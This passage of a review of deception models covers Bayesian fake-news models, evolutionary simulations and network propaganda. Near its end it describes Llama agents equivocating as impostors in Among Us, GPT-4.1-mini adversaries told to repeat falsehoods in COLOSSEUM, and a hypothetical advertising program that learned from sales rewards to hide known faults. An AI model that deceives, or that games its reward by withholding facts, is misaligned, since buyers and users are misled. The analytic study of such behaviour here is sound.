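Kopp regards the model as completely general because it has fitted a vast number of examples from biology, society and machines. That is weak evidence, since almost any deception will fit one of four such broad categories. A serious test would need cases that could fail to fit. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) puts two of the types into simulated populations. The classification does not predict how far a given forgery will change the buyer's beliefs, and Kopp acknowledges that the way people form and alter beliefs is hard to describe mathematically.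 Pinhanez, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a New Science of Disinformation*, call for separate theories of how disinformation travels and how people judge it, but they offer a research agenda rather than results.

### A hidden bias in the noise

The mathematician Dorje Brody has developed a model that does give numbers. In its simplest form, which Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, sets out, the receiver observes

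$$\xi = X + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is the fact she wants to know and ε is random noise. Let $X$ be 1 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and suppose that the buyer tests it with an unreliable gauge. The noise follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation ν. If her prior probability that the machine is sound is $q$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound}\mid \xi) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e^{-(\xi - 1/2)/\nu^2}}$$

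A reading above one half raises her probability that the machine is sound, and a reading below one half lowers it. With a prior of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a reading of 0.4, her probability falls to 0.03.

Disinformation adds a term $f$ to the noise, so the buyer observes $X + \varepsilon + f$ but still believes it is $X + \varepsilon$. If the seller has secretly adjusted the gauge to read 0.2 too high, it shows 0.6 instead of 0.4. Her probability that the machine is sound rises to 0.84, and she buys it. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but her assumption about the gauge is false.

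In Brody's own example, the bias has less effect. A receiver who starts at even odds and sees 0.73 gives the alternative $X = 0$ a probability of 0.0032. A bias of −0.093 raises this to 0.032, which is ten times as high but still too low to affect a decision. Brody argues that in practice the danger comes from repetition, because small biases accumulate.

Brody and Meier (2018), in *How to model fake news*, define fake news as a noise term whose average is not zero. This bias must also be hidden, since a receiver who knew its size would subtract it. By this definition, a gauge that reads high because of a manufacturing fault produces fake news, and so does a seller who exaggerates the virtues of a good machine. Brody's later papers add an intention to mislead to the definition. The model counts rumours and honest misunderstandings as ordinary noise, on the assumption that they cancel out,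 but a mistake that many people share may not.

A manipulator can also change how clearly the signal comes through, which the model represents by multiplying $X$ by the signal rate σ. Adding noise without a bias has the same effect as lowering σ. The added noise delays learning the truth but cannot permanently lead a receiver to the wrong answer, and doubling the noise makes learning take four times as long. In Borden–Kopp terms, degradation lowers σ, denial reduces it to zero, and corruption adds a bias. Subversion has no counterpart in the channel, because it changes the receiver's prior or her way of updating it.

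### How much bias is enough

For information that arrives continuously, Brody and Meier use

$$\eta_t = \sigma X t + B_t + F_t$$

The signal accumulates at rate σ, the noise $B_t$ is Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk), and $F_t$ is the fake news released by time $t$. An unaware receiver updates as though $F_t$ were zero. Her posterior is easiest to follow through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the machine is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty:

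$$L_t = L_0 + \sigma\eta_t - \tfrac12\sigma^2 t$$

Suppose the machine is faulty, so $X = 0$, and the seller adds a steady bias at rate μ. Then $\eta_t = \mu t + B_t$, and substituting this gives

$$L_t = L_0 + \sigma\left(\mu - \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\right)t + \sigma B_t$$

The noise grows only with the square root of time, so the middle term determines the outcome in the long run. If μ is greater than σ/2, the log-odds rise without limit and the buyer becomes certain that the faulty machine is sound. If μ is less than σ/2, she eventually learns that it is faulty. The threshold is σ/2 because she expects evidence to accumulate at rate 0 from a faulty machine and at rate σ from a sound one, and she settles on whichever is closer to the rate she observes.

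Brody remarks that a bias greater than the signal rate is enough to mislead the public. It is, but this calculation shows that half the signal rate is the actual threshold. With a signal rate of 1 per week, the results are:

| Bias μ | Average change in log-odds per week | What the buyer comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | It is faulty |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | It is faulty, but she takes longer to find out |
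| 0.5 | 0 | She never settles |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | It is sound |

The buyer starts with a probability of 0.3, or log-odds of −0.85. With a bias of 0.8, her log-odds reach zero after about three weeks on average, and she is then ready to buy.

The threshold matters less when there is a deadline. In one of Brody and Meier's simulated referendums, the signal rate is 0.3 and someone releases fake news at rate 0.5, well above the threshold. By polling day the fake news has moved unaware voters by little more than two percentage points, but that is enough to change the result. A bias below the threshold could also change the result of a close vote.

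### Receivers who expect fake news

Brody and Meier distinguish three categories of receiver:

- Category I receivers don't realise that the information may contain fake news.
- Category II receivers know that it may, but not when anyone releases it.
- Category III receivers know exactly what the fake news contributes and subtract it. Brody and Meier regard them as an idealisation.

In the referendum, Category II voters overcorrect before the fake news appears because they are already allowing for it. Once it appears, they remove most of its effect. Brody and Meier conclude that merely knowing that fake news may be in circulation is a powerful antidote.

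These voters know more than "merely" suggests. Their updating formula includes the strength of the fake news, how it develops after release, and the probabilities of different release times. A general warning that some stories are false provides none of this information. Brody (2025) states the result more carefully in *Mathematical Politics*, saying that knowing the statistical distribution of the bias is enough to remove almost all of its effect. He therefore wants fact-checkers to publish detailed statistics about their findings as well as verdicts on individual claims.

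Expecting disinformation can also lead people away from the truth. Suppose an honest seller has a sound machine, the signal rate is 1, and the buyer is certain that he is adding a bias of 0.8. She subtracts this bias, so her log-odds that the machine is sound fall by 0.3 a week on average, and she becomes convinced that it is faulty. Brody sees the same danger in people who believe unfounded conspiracy theories and dismiss inconvenient facts as fake news.

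To study elections, Brody and Meier let each false story grow in strength and then fade, with new ones appearing at random. In about 30 per cent of 100,000 simulated elections with unaware voters, fake news gave victory to a candidate who would otherwise have lost. That figure depends on the strength and frequency they chose for the stories, so it is not an estimate for any real election. They point out that raising either would increase it. In a more detailed simulation, with a million voters who weigh each candidate's politics, health and character, fake news narrowed the lead of a candidate who should have won comfortably.

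Brody and Meier say that their simulated polls move in ways that resemble the 2016 US presidential campaign, but they do not estimate the bias from data or use it to predict a result. The signal-plus-noise idea has stronger support from finance. Brody reports that a model of this kind, with fewer parameters, fitted the market prices of contracts on future asset prices better than the models of many mainstream investment banks, though this did not test the effect of a hidden bias.

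### Tenacious Bayesians

A receiver can also keep believing a falsehood without disinformation. In Brody's 2022 simulations, people start 99 per cent sure of the wrong alternative and then receive honest but noisy evidence at a signal rate of 1 per year. After two years, most have hardly changed their minds, although they follow Bayes' rule exactly. Brody calls them "tenacious Bayesians".

He explains this with a typical learning time of $1/(\sigma\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta^2$ is the variance of the person's belief about $X$. This is 4 years for someone at even odds and about 101 years for someone who is 99 per cent sure. However, the formula averages over possible outcomes weighted by the person's own beliefs, so for someone this confident it gives little weight to the case where she is wrong. The log-odds show more directly how long she takes to correct a false belief. If she is 99 per cent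 sure of a falsehood, her log-odds of the truth start at −4.6. Honest evidence adds 0.5 a year on average, whatever her starting point, so she reaches even odds after about nine years. Someone who is only 80 per cent sure of the falsehood takes about three.

Brody uses the result to argue that confirmation bias, the tendency to read mixed evidence as support for what one already thinks, is partly compatible with Bayes' rule. If there are only two alternatives and two people interpret the evidence in the same way, the evidence moves their log-odds equally and in the same direction, so it can't make each of them more confident in opposite views. With more than two alternatives, the same evidence can push them further apart. Brody simulates two people who receive the same evidence about five alternatives, each starting with 96 per cent probability on a different wrong one. At a signal rate of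 0.2, their views tended to drift slightly further apart for some 40 years in about half the runs. At a rate of 2.2, the distance between their views typically halved within two years. Brody doesn't claim to explain confirmation bias completely, and these are simulations rather than experiments with people.

Brody suggests that adding noise might help when facts correct a false belief too slowly. When he quadrupled the noise without the simulated people's knowledge, about 15 per cent of them abandoned the false belief considerably sooner. The method resembles heating a metal and letting it cool to remove defects. But unbiased noise is as likely to push people towards a falsehood as away from one, and the method is a form of manipulation because people would have to remain unaware of the noise.

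If a person gives the truth a probability of exactly zero and there are only two alternatives, no evidence will change his mind. With three or more, he settles confidently on one false alternative until the evidence against it builds up, then jumps to another. Brody proposes this pattern as a statistical sign of a "pathological liar", by which he means someone who knows the truth but refuses to admit it. Suppose the gearbox is broken and the seller blames first the pump, then the belt, then the pump again. This is equally consistent with a seller who has ruled out admitting the truth and an honest one who is convinced that the gearbox can't break.

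### A game of information

Senders can also compete over how much the public learns. In Brody's election model, the candidate leading in the polls benefits from a low signal rate, because voters who learn nothing don't change their minds. A candidate with 52 per cent support is nearly certain to win if voters learn almost nothing new. The trailing candidate wants voters to learn as much as possible.

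The seller is like the candidate who is behind, because his buyer starts at 0.3. However high he sets the signal rate, his chance of a sale stays below 30 per cent. He made a sale 60 per cent of the time with the inspector who passed some faulty machines, because he could choose which errors the inspector made and not just how many.

Brody (2026), in *A game of information*, lets two campaigns, A and B, choose their signal rates before a vote, without knowing each other's choice. Each rate must lie between 0 and 1. A leads and wants the public to learn little, while B wants it to learn a lot. The noise in their messages has correlation ρ, which is positive if the same rumours distort both. A Bayesian who hears both sources learns at a combined rate σ, given by

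$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_B^2 + \frac{(\sigma_A - \rho\,\sigma_B)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Silence has an unusual meaning here. A campaign with a signal rate of zero still produces noise, and the public can use that noise to clean up the other campaign's message, much as a second microphone can help to remove background sound from a recording. The effect is large when the correlation is 0.8:

| A's rate | Combined rate if B sends only noise | Combined rate if B sends at rate 1 |
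|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.625 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If B sends at its full rate of 1, A does best to send at a rate of 0.8 rather than send only noise. At that rate, A's message adds nothing to what the public learns from B. But B would then do better to send only noise and let the public learn from A. In Brody's solution, A therefore sets its rate to 1/(2ρ), or 0.625, which makes B indifferent between sending at full rate and sending only noise. B sends only noise with probability 1 − 1/(2ρ²), or about 0.22, and otherwise sends at full rate.

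When the correlation is between 0 and about 0.71, no randomisation is needed, and A sets its rate equal to the correlation while B sends at rate 1. When the correlation is negative, A sends only noise.

The randomised solution is flawed because Brody derives it from the average combined rate, whereas the campaigns care about the probability of winning, which does not change in proportion to that rate. Suppose A has 60 per cent support, the vote is at time 1, and B randomises as prescribed. A then wins with probability 0.67 if it sets its rate to 0.625, but with probability 0.71 if it sends only noise. A would therefore abandon the prescribed strategy, so the solution is not an equilibrium of the election in this case. The solutions without randomisation still hold because they depend only on which combined rate is higher.

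### When disinformation helps the truth

Now let B add a hidden bias of up to 1 in either direction. A knows that there is a bias but not how large it is, and the public doesn't know about it at all. The public in effect forms a weighted sum of the two messages, in which B's message has the weight

$$\frac{\sigma_B - \rho\,\sigma_A}{\sigma(1-\rho^2)}$$

This weight is negative if the correlation $\rho$ is positive and the honest source sends at a rate $\sigma_A$ greater than $\sigma_B/\rho$. A bias in B's message then pushes the public opposite to the direction B intended.

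Suppose the buyer hears from both an honest mechanic and the seller of a faulty machine. The mechanic's signal rate is 1 and the seller's is 0.5, and the seller adds a bias of 0.5 towards "sound". The table shows the average weekly change in her log-odds.

| Whom she hears | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| The seller alone | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Both, with unrelated noise | −0.625 | −0.375 |
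| Both, with noise correlation 0.8 | −0.625 | −1.04 |

The seller alone convinces the buyer that the machine is sound. Adding a mechanic whose errors are unrelated to the seller's prevents this, though the seller's bias still slows her discovery of the fault. If the same vibration in the workshop disturbs both men's readings, the bias speeds up her discovery. She notices that the seller's readings are higher than the mechanic's, attributes the difference to vibration that must have raised the mechanic's readings too, and corrects the mechanic's readings downwards.

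An honest source can help without reversing the effect. If the mechanic and the seller have equal signal rates, the bias needed to convince her of the falsehood rises from half the seller's signal rate to the full rate, whatever the correlation.

Brody advises political parties to send clear messages of their own rather than concentrate on countering disinformation. But Brody and Yuasa (2025), in *How fake news can turn against its spreader*, acknowledge that the conditions for a reversal cannot always be ensured. In the 2026 game, B can prevent a reversal by sending at its full rate, because A's rate cannot exceed 1. If B expects a reversal, it can also lie in the opposite direction.

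Brody's solution to the game with disinformation again depends on the correlation. If it is negative, B uses the maximum bias and its full signal rate, and A sends only noise. If it is zero or positive, B gives its bias whichever sign will hurt A. A may then set its rate to 1/(2ρ) while B randomises between silence and its full rate, but only under certain conditions:

- The correlation must be at least 0.5, since A's rate cannot exceed 1.
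- If the correlation is below about 0.71, A's initial support must lie between two bounds that depend on the correlation and the time until the vote.
- If the correlation is higher, A's support must lie outside the corresponding bounds. For a correlation of 0.8 and a vote at time 1, it must be at least 0.42 or at most 0.04.

Otherwise both campaigns send at their full rate.

The conditions for randomising contain an error, so that part of the result is unusable until it is corrected. The conditions hold when the correlation is 0.8, the vote is at time 1 and the public is evenly divided, but the formula for B's probability of silence then gives about 2.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

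The advice that a leader should speak up is easier to check. Suppose A has 60 per cent support, the noise is uncorrelated, the vote is at time 1, and B sends at its full rate.

| | A sends only noise | A sends at its full rate |
|---|---|---|
| B is honest | A wins with probability 0.68 | 0.64 |
| B uses the maximum bias | 0.33 | 0.42 |

A leader who should keep quiet against an honest opponent should therefore speak as clearly as possible if the opponent spreads disinformation. This is a result about the model, and Brody doesn't compare the game with data from any campaign.

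### What a correction costs

Information theory can also measure how long a correction has to be. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (Lastras, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants her to be able to prove everything he can prove. A sentence rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. Let $p_s$ be the fraction of worlds that the sender's knowledge leaves open, and $p_r$ the fraction that the receiver's beliefs leave open.

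An ignorant receiver has ruled out too little, so the sender's worlds are all among hers. A misinformed receiver has ruled out every world that the sender considers possible. If both know what she believes, the number of bits the sender needs, divided by the total number of worlds, is approximately

$$\text{ignorance: } \Lambda(p_s,\; p_r-p_s) \qquad\qquad \text{misinformation: } \Lambda(p_s,\; 1-p_r-p_s)$$

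$$\text{where } \Lambda(a,b) = a\log_2\frac{a+b}{a} + b\log_2\frac{a+b}{b}$$

To inform an ignorant receiver, the sender has to pick out his worlds from those she considers possible, but to correct a misinformed receiver, he has to pick them out from those she has ruled out.

Suppose a machine could be in any of 1,000 conditions, and a mechanic has narrowed them down to 100. The costs of telling the buyer which 100 remain are:

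| Conditions the buyer considers possible | Bits if she is ignorant | Bits if she is misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 48 | 451 |
| 200 | 200 | 435 |
| 500 | 361 | 361 |
| 800 | 435 | 200 |

Lastras and colleagues compare the number of bits needed to correct a misinformed receiver with the number needed to inform an ignorant one. They conclude that the ratio grows without limit as the receiver becomes more opinionated, meaning that she considers fewer possibilities. This happens mainly because an ignorant receiver with precise beliefs already knows almost everything, so she needs very few bits. The number needed to correct a misinformed receiver levels off at about 453. When the receiver's beliefs are vague, correcting misinformation takes fewer bits than correcting ignorance, because learning that she is wrong rules out most of the possibilities at once.

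These bounds are mathematical results. Lastras and colleagues' experiments use synthetic data and test coding methods for other tasks. The bounds assume a cooperative receiver who gives up her false belief as soon as the sender contradicts it. They measure the length of the message but not the evidence needed to make her accept it, which could take years to accumulate for a tenacious Bayesian.

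## Deception and disinformation in simulated populations

The models described so far contain only a few agents. In a market with many traders, whether lying survives also depends on who copies whom and on how cheated traders treat the next person they meet. Researchers study this by building a definition of deception into a simulation's rules and recording which behaviours spread. The results depend on the chosen definition and parameter values.

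### Deceivers who rewrite memories

Kopp and colleagues based their simulation on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an example of this game, two traders meet and each either deals fairly or cheats. Two fair traders score 3 each, and two cheats score 1 each. If a cheat meets a fair trader, the cheat scores 5 and the fair trader scores 0. A trader always scores more by cheating in a single meeting, so fair dealing needs some other support, such as traders who respond to how others have behaved.

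In the simulation, 50 agents meet in random pairs, and each follows one of seven strategies. Some always cheat, some always cooperate, and those playing "tit for tat" copy the last move made against them. Tit for tat normally punishes the opponent who cheated, but these agents cannot recognise each other and remember only the last three moves they faced. A tit-for-tat agent cheated by one opponent therefore cheats the next one it meets. In each generation, two offspring replace the two agents with the lowest scores. High scorers are more likely to become parents, and offspring inherit both a strategy and any method of deception, with occasional mutations.

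A deceiver alters its opponent's memory just before they play. The simulation includes two of the four Borden–Kopp types. Degradation replaces the three remembered moves with random ones, which creates uncertainty, while corruption turns every remembered cheat into a fair deal, which creates a false belief. The deceiver pays a cost in every game, even if the deception changes nothing. Before that cost, a cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player scores:

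| The victim's previous opponent | No deception | Degradation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealt fairly | 5 | 3 on average | 5 |
| Cheated | 1 | 3 on average | 5 |

Degradation therefore helps a cheat only against victims who were recently cheated, and it hurts the cheat against the rest. Corruption never lowers the cheat's score before costs. This helps explain why degradation could not sustain itself at costs above about 0.2, while corruption spread readily until the cost reached about 0.9.

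When agents could deceive at no loss to themselves, cheats took over almost the entire population, in just over 2,600 generations with degradation and just over 500 with corruption. When deceiving involved a loss, some cooperators survived. Ordinary cheats gradually displaced the deceiving ones because they benefited from the confusion without that loss, but the few remaining deceivers continued to disrupt cooperation. Science Trends' *Understanding The Inner Workings Of "Fake News"*, a summary of the study for general readers, says that deceivers making up about 1 per cent of the population were enough to disrupt it. That is half an agent in a population of 50, so the figure only makes sense as an average that includes periods with no deceivers.

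The agents' inability to recognise each other probably contributes to this large effect. If a tit-for-tat player falsely remembers a cheat, he cheats his next partner, who then cheats someone else. In a population made up only of tit-for-tat players, this chain of cheating would never end. Real buyers can remember a dishonest seller's name and warn others. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't do this. They also tested only one set of payoffs and assumed that spending more on a deception does not make it work better.

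Kopp and colleagues compare the spread of corruption to an epidemic. Deceivers multiply and then fade, and cheats remain common for many generations before cooperators recover and the cycle repeats. To test the comparison, they fitted equations in which agents change groups either spontaneously or after meeting members of other groups. They call the fit remarkably good because the estimated group sizes kept adding up to the whole population to four decimal places. But their fitting method guarantees this, since it uses the same terms for every group and the true shares always add up to one. The resemblance to social media is indirect, because agents in the simulation don't forward messages. Deception spreads through inheritance, and the decision to replace only two agents per generation limits its speed.

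Kopp and colleagues define deception as an act that aims to create or maintain a false belief, but their simulated deceivers edit memories directly. That is closer to the philosophers' example of implanting a belief by brain surgery than to telling a lie. They also count a deception as successful if it raises the deceiver's payoff, whether or not it creates or maintains a false belief.

### Deceivers, punishers and interrogators

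Cheated agents can do more in *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), which simulates populations of 100. The agents play a public goods game in which five of them may each pay 1 into a pool. The pool is tripled and shared equally among all five. If everyone pays, each gains 2. If one agent holds back, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4, so free-riding is tempting. Agents can also stay out of the game for a payoff of 0.3, and they tend to copy others who do better.

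The pool stands for shared knowledge, and paying into it stands for contributing truthful information. Defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers contribute nothing either but pass for contributors, so ordinary punishers leave them alone and only interrogators can catch them. A deceiver's cost, before scaling for the number of agents in each game, is

$$\underbrace{n(1-t)(1-k)}_{\text{mental effort}} \;+\; \underbrace{n_I(1-k)\,\Gamma}_{\text{risk of exposure}}$$

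Here $n$ is the number of agents to fool, $t$ is trust (the share of the population that does not openly defect), $k$ is the deceiver's skill, $n_I$ is the number of interrogators and $\Gamma$ is the penalty. The standard settings are $k = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 0.8$.

Sarkadi and colleagues compared several ways of punishing defectors in the game. Central punishers give up a fixed amount of payoff in advance, while individual punishers give up some for each defector they punish. The table shows the average results when agents always copy a better-performing strategy. The rest of the population stays out of the game.

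| Deceivers present? | Who does the policing | Contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Central and individual punishers | 99% | 0% |
| Yes | Central and individual punishers | 20% | 62% |
| Yes | Central punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 59% |
| Yes | Individual punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 60% |
| Yes | Central punishers who also interrogate | 13% | 60% |
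| Yes | Individual punishers who also interrogate | 77% | 16% |

Only the last arrangement restored cooperation. Even there, about 74 per cent of the population policed others, only 3 per cent contributed without policing anyone, and about 6 per cent were deceivers. When agents copied success less strictly, the share of contributors under this arrangement fell to 28 per cent.

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised policing can overcome deception, but their result depends on a very small margin. In a population of individual punishers who also interrogate, a single agent who contributes but does no policing pays a tax of 0.5, according to the published formulas. Each of the others pays 0.5 to interrogate him but gets back about 0.005 from his tax. They do slightly better than he does, so nobody copies him. If interrogation cost 0.51 instead, he would do better and others would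 copy him. The advantage of not policing would then grow, because the remaining interrogators would have more agents to question. With less strict copying, a difference of 0.005 would have little effect on whom agents copy, which probably explains why decentralised policing worked so much less well under that condition.

Other results also follow from the formula for a deceiver's cost. Sarkadi and colleagues find that deception becomes the stable strategy when communicative skill approaches its maximum. But both terms of the formula contain $1-k$, so a perfectly skilled deceiver's cost is zero by assumption. The cost is also zero, even for an unskilled deceiver, if nobody openly defects and there are no interrogators.

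It is also doubtful whether lying takes extra effort. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) describes a psychological theory that lying and telling the truth make the same mental demands. If that theory is right, the model should penalize deception only for the risk of exposure.

In the payoffs, a false contribution has the same effect as no contribution, because nobody acts on the false information. We can therefore learn from the simulation how disguised free-riding spreads, but little about the damage that false beliefs cause. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest the drug market Silk Road as a real example of decentralised policing, because its users checked sellers' histories on a public forum and earned rewards for exposing bad sellers.

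They also apply their results to "hybrid" societies, in which people and machines interact, although nothing in the model distinguishes a human from a machine. Sarkadi's 2024 paper proposes DAMAS, a framework for modelling such societies in more detail. It defines deception as an agent's intentional process of making a target believe something the agent thinks is false, in pursuit of a further goal. This requires agents that can model each other's minds, like the theory-of-mind programs described earlier. The agents in the 2021 simulation have only strategies and payoffs, so they cannot meet the definition.

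Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, study a different kind of policing, in which regulators oversee companies that generate information with AI. In their equations, the share of companies producing true information grows when

$$y(R+L) + zF(1+\alpha) > C$$

Here $y$ is the share of users who adopt the information and $z$ is the share of regulators who enforce the rules. $R$ is the revenue from true information, $L$ is the loss of reputation from false information, $F$ is the reward for compliance, $\alpha F$ is the fine, and $C$ is the cost of producing true information. The inequality contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that neither regulation nor market incentives can succeed alone, because a large enough fine satisfies it even if no users adopt the information, as long as regulators enforce the rules. The model also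 leaves out anyone who makes money from fake news, because its companies earn no revenue from false information that users believe and produce it only to avoid the cost of accuracy.

### Sharing an article that may be false

Network models also specify who hears from whom. *A Model of Online Misinformation* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius, describes users who, one after another, receive an article that may contain misinformation and decide whether to share it. Users have political leanings and enjoy it when others respond well to what they share, but they don't want to be called out for spreading falsehoods.

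A simplified version with invented figures shows how these motives interact. Suppose a user gains 1 if the next reader shares her views, and loses 4 if the next reader disagrees with her and the article is false. If $h$ is the proportion of like-minded readers and $q$ is the probability that the article is false, she shares it when

$$h > 4q(1-h)$$

If the article has a 10 per cent chance of being false, she shares it as long as at least 29 per cent of her readers are like-minded. If the chance is 50 per cent, she needs more than two-thirds. Dubious articles therefore spread widely only among like-minded people.

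Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius's main result is that when articles are unreliable, a platform's engagement-maximising algorithm shows them to like-minded users, creating a "filter bubble". Filter bubbles become more likely as society becomes more polarised and content more divisive. Decisions to share also reinforce each other, because a user gains more from sharing when she expects others to pass the article on.

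The model does not require anyone to lie or intend to deceive. A user may sincerely believe the article, and the platform profits from attention whether or not readers end up misinformed. The result depends on users' fear of exposure. In the simplified version, if users faced no penalty for being called out, they would share dubious articles with any audience and the platform would not need a bubble.

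### Misleading policymakers with true results

A propagandist can also mislead people on a network using only true statements. The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), which was inspired by the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Scientists in the model test whether a new option works better than a familiar one and share their results with each other. Policymakers, who do no experiments, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that happen to favour the worse option.

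The policymakers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they treat the results the propagandist selects as ordinary evidence. The main result is that the policymakers can become convinced of a falsehood while the scientists, who see the full range of results, agree on the truth.

In a simplified case, suppose that a new type of machine completes a job either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and that the true figure is 60. In each round, ten workshops test it on ten jobs each. Every success multiplies the buyer's odds in favour of the machine by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. An average test produces six successes and four failures, or two net successes. About 17 per cent of tests produce fewer than five successes, and the propagandist sends the buyer any of these results that the buyer has not received directly.

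| Workshops she hears from directly | Average net successes per round, without the propagandist | With the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +6 | +2.7 |

With one direct source, the buyer gradually becomes certain that the machine is bad, although every result she sees is genuine. Adding more workshops would make this worse if she still heard directly from only one, because the propagandist would have more misleading results to choose from. Larger tests would protect her, because if each workshop ran 100 jobs, fewer than 2 per cent of tests would show a success rate below 50 per cent.

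In the published simulations, too, propaganda works best when studies are small, the real difference is slight and policymakers hear from few scientists. The paper also considers a propagandist who pays for his own research and publishes only what suits him. With enough money for 100 jobs, he would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one misleading result if he ran ten small tests, but less than a 2 per cent chance if he ran one large test.

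In Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's model, deception consists of selective reporting, so a definition that required a false statement would exclude it. The policymakers' mistake resembles that of Brody's unaware receivers, who don't know that anyone has added a bias to the noise.

### Language models playing *Among Us*

Experiments with language models let agents choose their own words. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks, but one or more are secretly impostors who try to kill them. After someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by completing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once they equal the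 crew in number.

Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to classify nearly 35,000 statements from these discussions. According to its labels, 98 per cent were directives, meant to get someone to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Claims presented as fact made up 1.7 per cent of impostors' statements and 0.5 per cent of crewmates'.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the reliability checks. When Gemini classified all the statements three times, it gave only 41 per cent of them the same label every time. Almost all the others got the same label twice. If 98 per cent of the statements were plainly directives, the labels should have matched far more often. Two human coders agreed on only 72 per cent of a sample of 50 statements.

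The labels for deception were more consistent, with 87 per cent identical across three runs. They follow a psychological classification rather than any of the logical definitions:

| Label | Meaning | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague language that misleads while remaining technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Stating something known to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
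| Missing or uninterpretable | Too incomplete to classify | 6.0% |

In the logicians' terms, falsification is lying, equivocation is close to a misleading truth and concealment is withholding. The labels describe the wording, so they don't show whether anyone believed it. They also include no category for honest statements, so the percentages describe how the deceptive statements were divided, not how often the agents deceived. An innocent crewmate who says he was near the storage room but didn't really see anything may be telling the truth, but his words closely match the study's example of equivocation.

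None of the forms of deception reliably predicted which side won. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind. The finding about victory depends partly on the rules, because in a game with five crewmates and three impostors, the impostors win after only two deaths, which leaves little time for speech to affect the outcome. The study also used only one model, released in 2024, so stronger models may lie more often or more effectively.

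### Repeating one false claim

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether other agents believed a falsehood, which the *Among Us* study did not measure. COLOSSEUM is a system for testing whether groups of language-model agents work against a shared task. In one experiment, copies of GPT-4.1-mini tried to schedule meetings that as many agents as possible could attend. Several adversaries repeatedly told the others that a particular agent was away on a trip all week.

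The researchers tested six kinds of communication network, including a chain, a star with one agent at the centre, and a complete network where every agent could talk to every other. In most networks, belief in the false claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries repeating it. The agents seem to have treated each repetition as further evidence. A careful receiver who realised the adversaries were working together would have given little weight to the second repetition and even less to the fifth.

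The team's overall score did not fall as consistently as the accuracy of its beliefs. A false belief about one agent's availability affects only some meetings, so deceiving many agents may do little damage to the schedule. When each adversary instead spread a false claim about a different agent, fewer agents believed the claims, but the team's score fell more. These results illustrate Sobel's distinction between deception and damage.

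The shape of the network also mattered when the adversaries spread different claims. Belief in these claims often stayed low in star and complete networks, where no two agents were more than two steps apart and honest agents could easily check a claim with others. Nakamura and colleagues also found that having agents verify claims significantly reduced the adversaries' influence.

The experiment measures how far an assigned falsehood spreads and how much harm it does. The researchers told the adversaries what to do, so the experiment does not show whether language models would choose to spread falsehoods on their own. The results depend on the scheduling task, the number of adversaries and the use of the same model for every agent. A group of different models might not all accept the same false claim.

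## Whether deception requires an intention to deceive

The adversaries in Nakamura and colleagues' scheduling experiment spread a falsehood because researchers told them to, and the cheats in the population models have no intentions. Whether either group deceives anyone depends on the definition of deception, and the definitions in this literature differ on more than whether intention is required.

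### Seven cases

In an honest mistake, the seller thinks his faulty machine is sound, says so and makes a sale. In the other cases with a seller, he knows the machine's condition. He may tell a lie that the buyer doesn't believe because she has already seen the broken gearbox. He may mislead her by truthfully saying that a mechanic serviced the machine last month. He may also say nothing, in a case where sellers never volunteer faults and an old advertisement has already convinced her that the machine is sound. In the lie told for her good, the machine is sound but would set fire to her old wiring. She ignores all warnings about the wiring, so he tells her the machine is faulty, and she goes home without it.

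The last two cases have no seller. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes but no sting, and the stripes keep birds away. A program writes advertisements for second-hand machines. During training, it earned a point for every sale. Advertisements that left out faults sold more machines, so the program now leaves them out, although it has the repair records. Its developers wanted sales and never thought about faults.

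The table shows whether each case is deception, assuming that the honest mistake happens once, that the other behaviour is regular, and that a buyer who hasn't seen a fault would believe anyone who admitted it.

| Case | BIC | Sobel | Skyrms | Ward and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lie not believed | No | No | No | No | No |
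| Misleading truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If silence is a signal |
| Lie for her good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If he gains by it |
| Hoverfly | No | If it could have looked different | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Advertising program | If it has beliefs and intentions | Yes | Yes | If a guaranteed sale would change what it writes | If it has beliefs |

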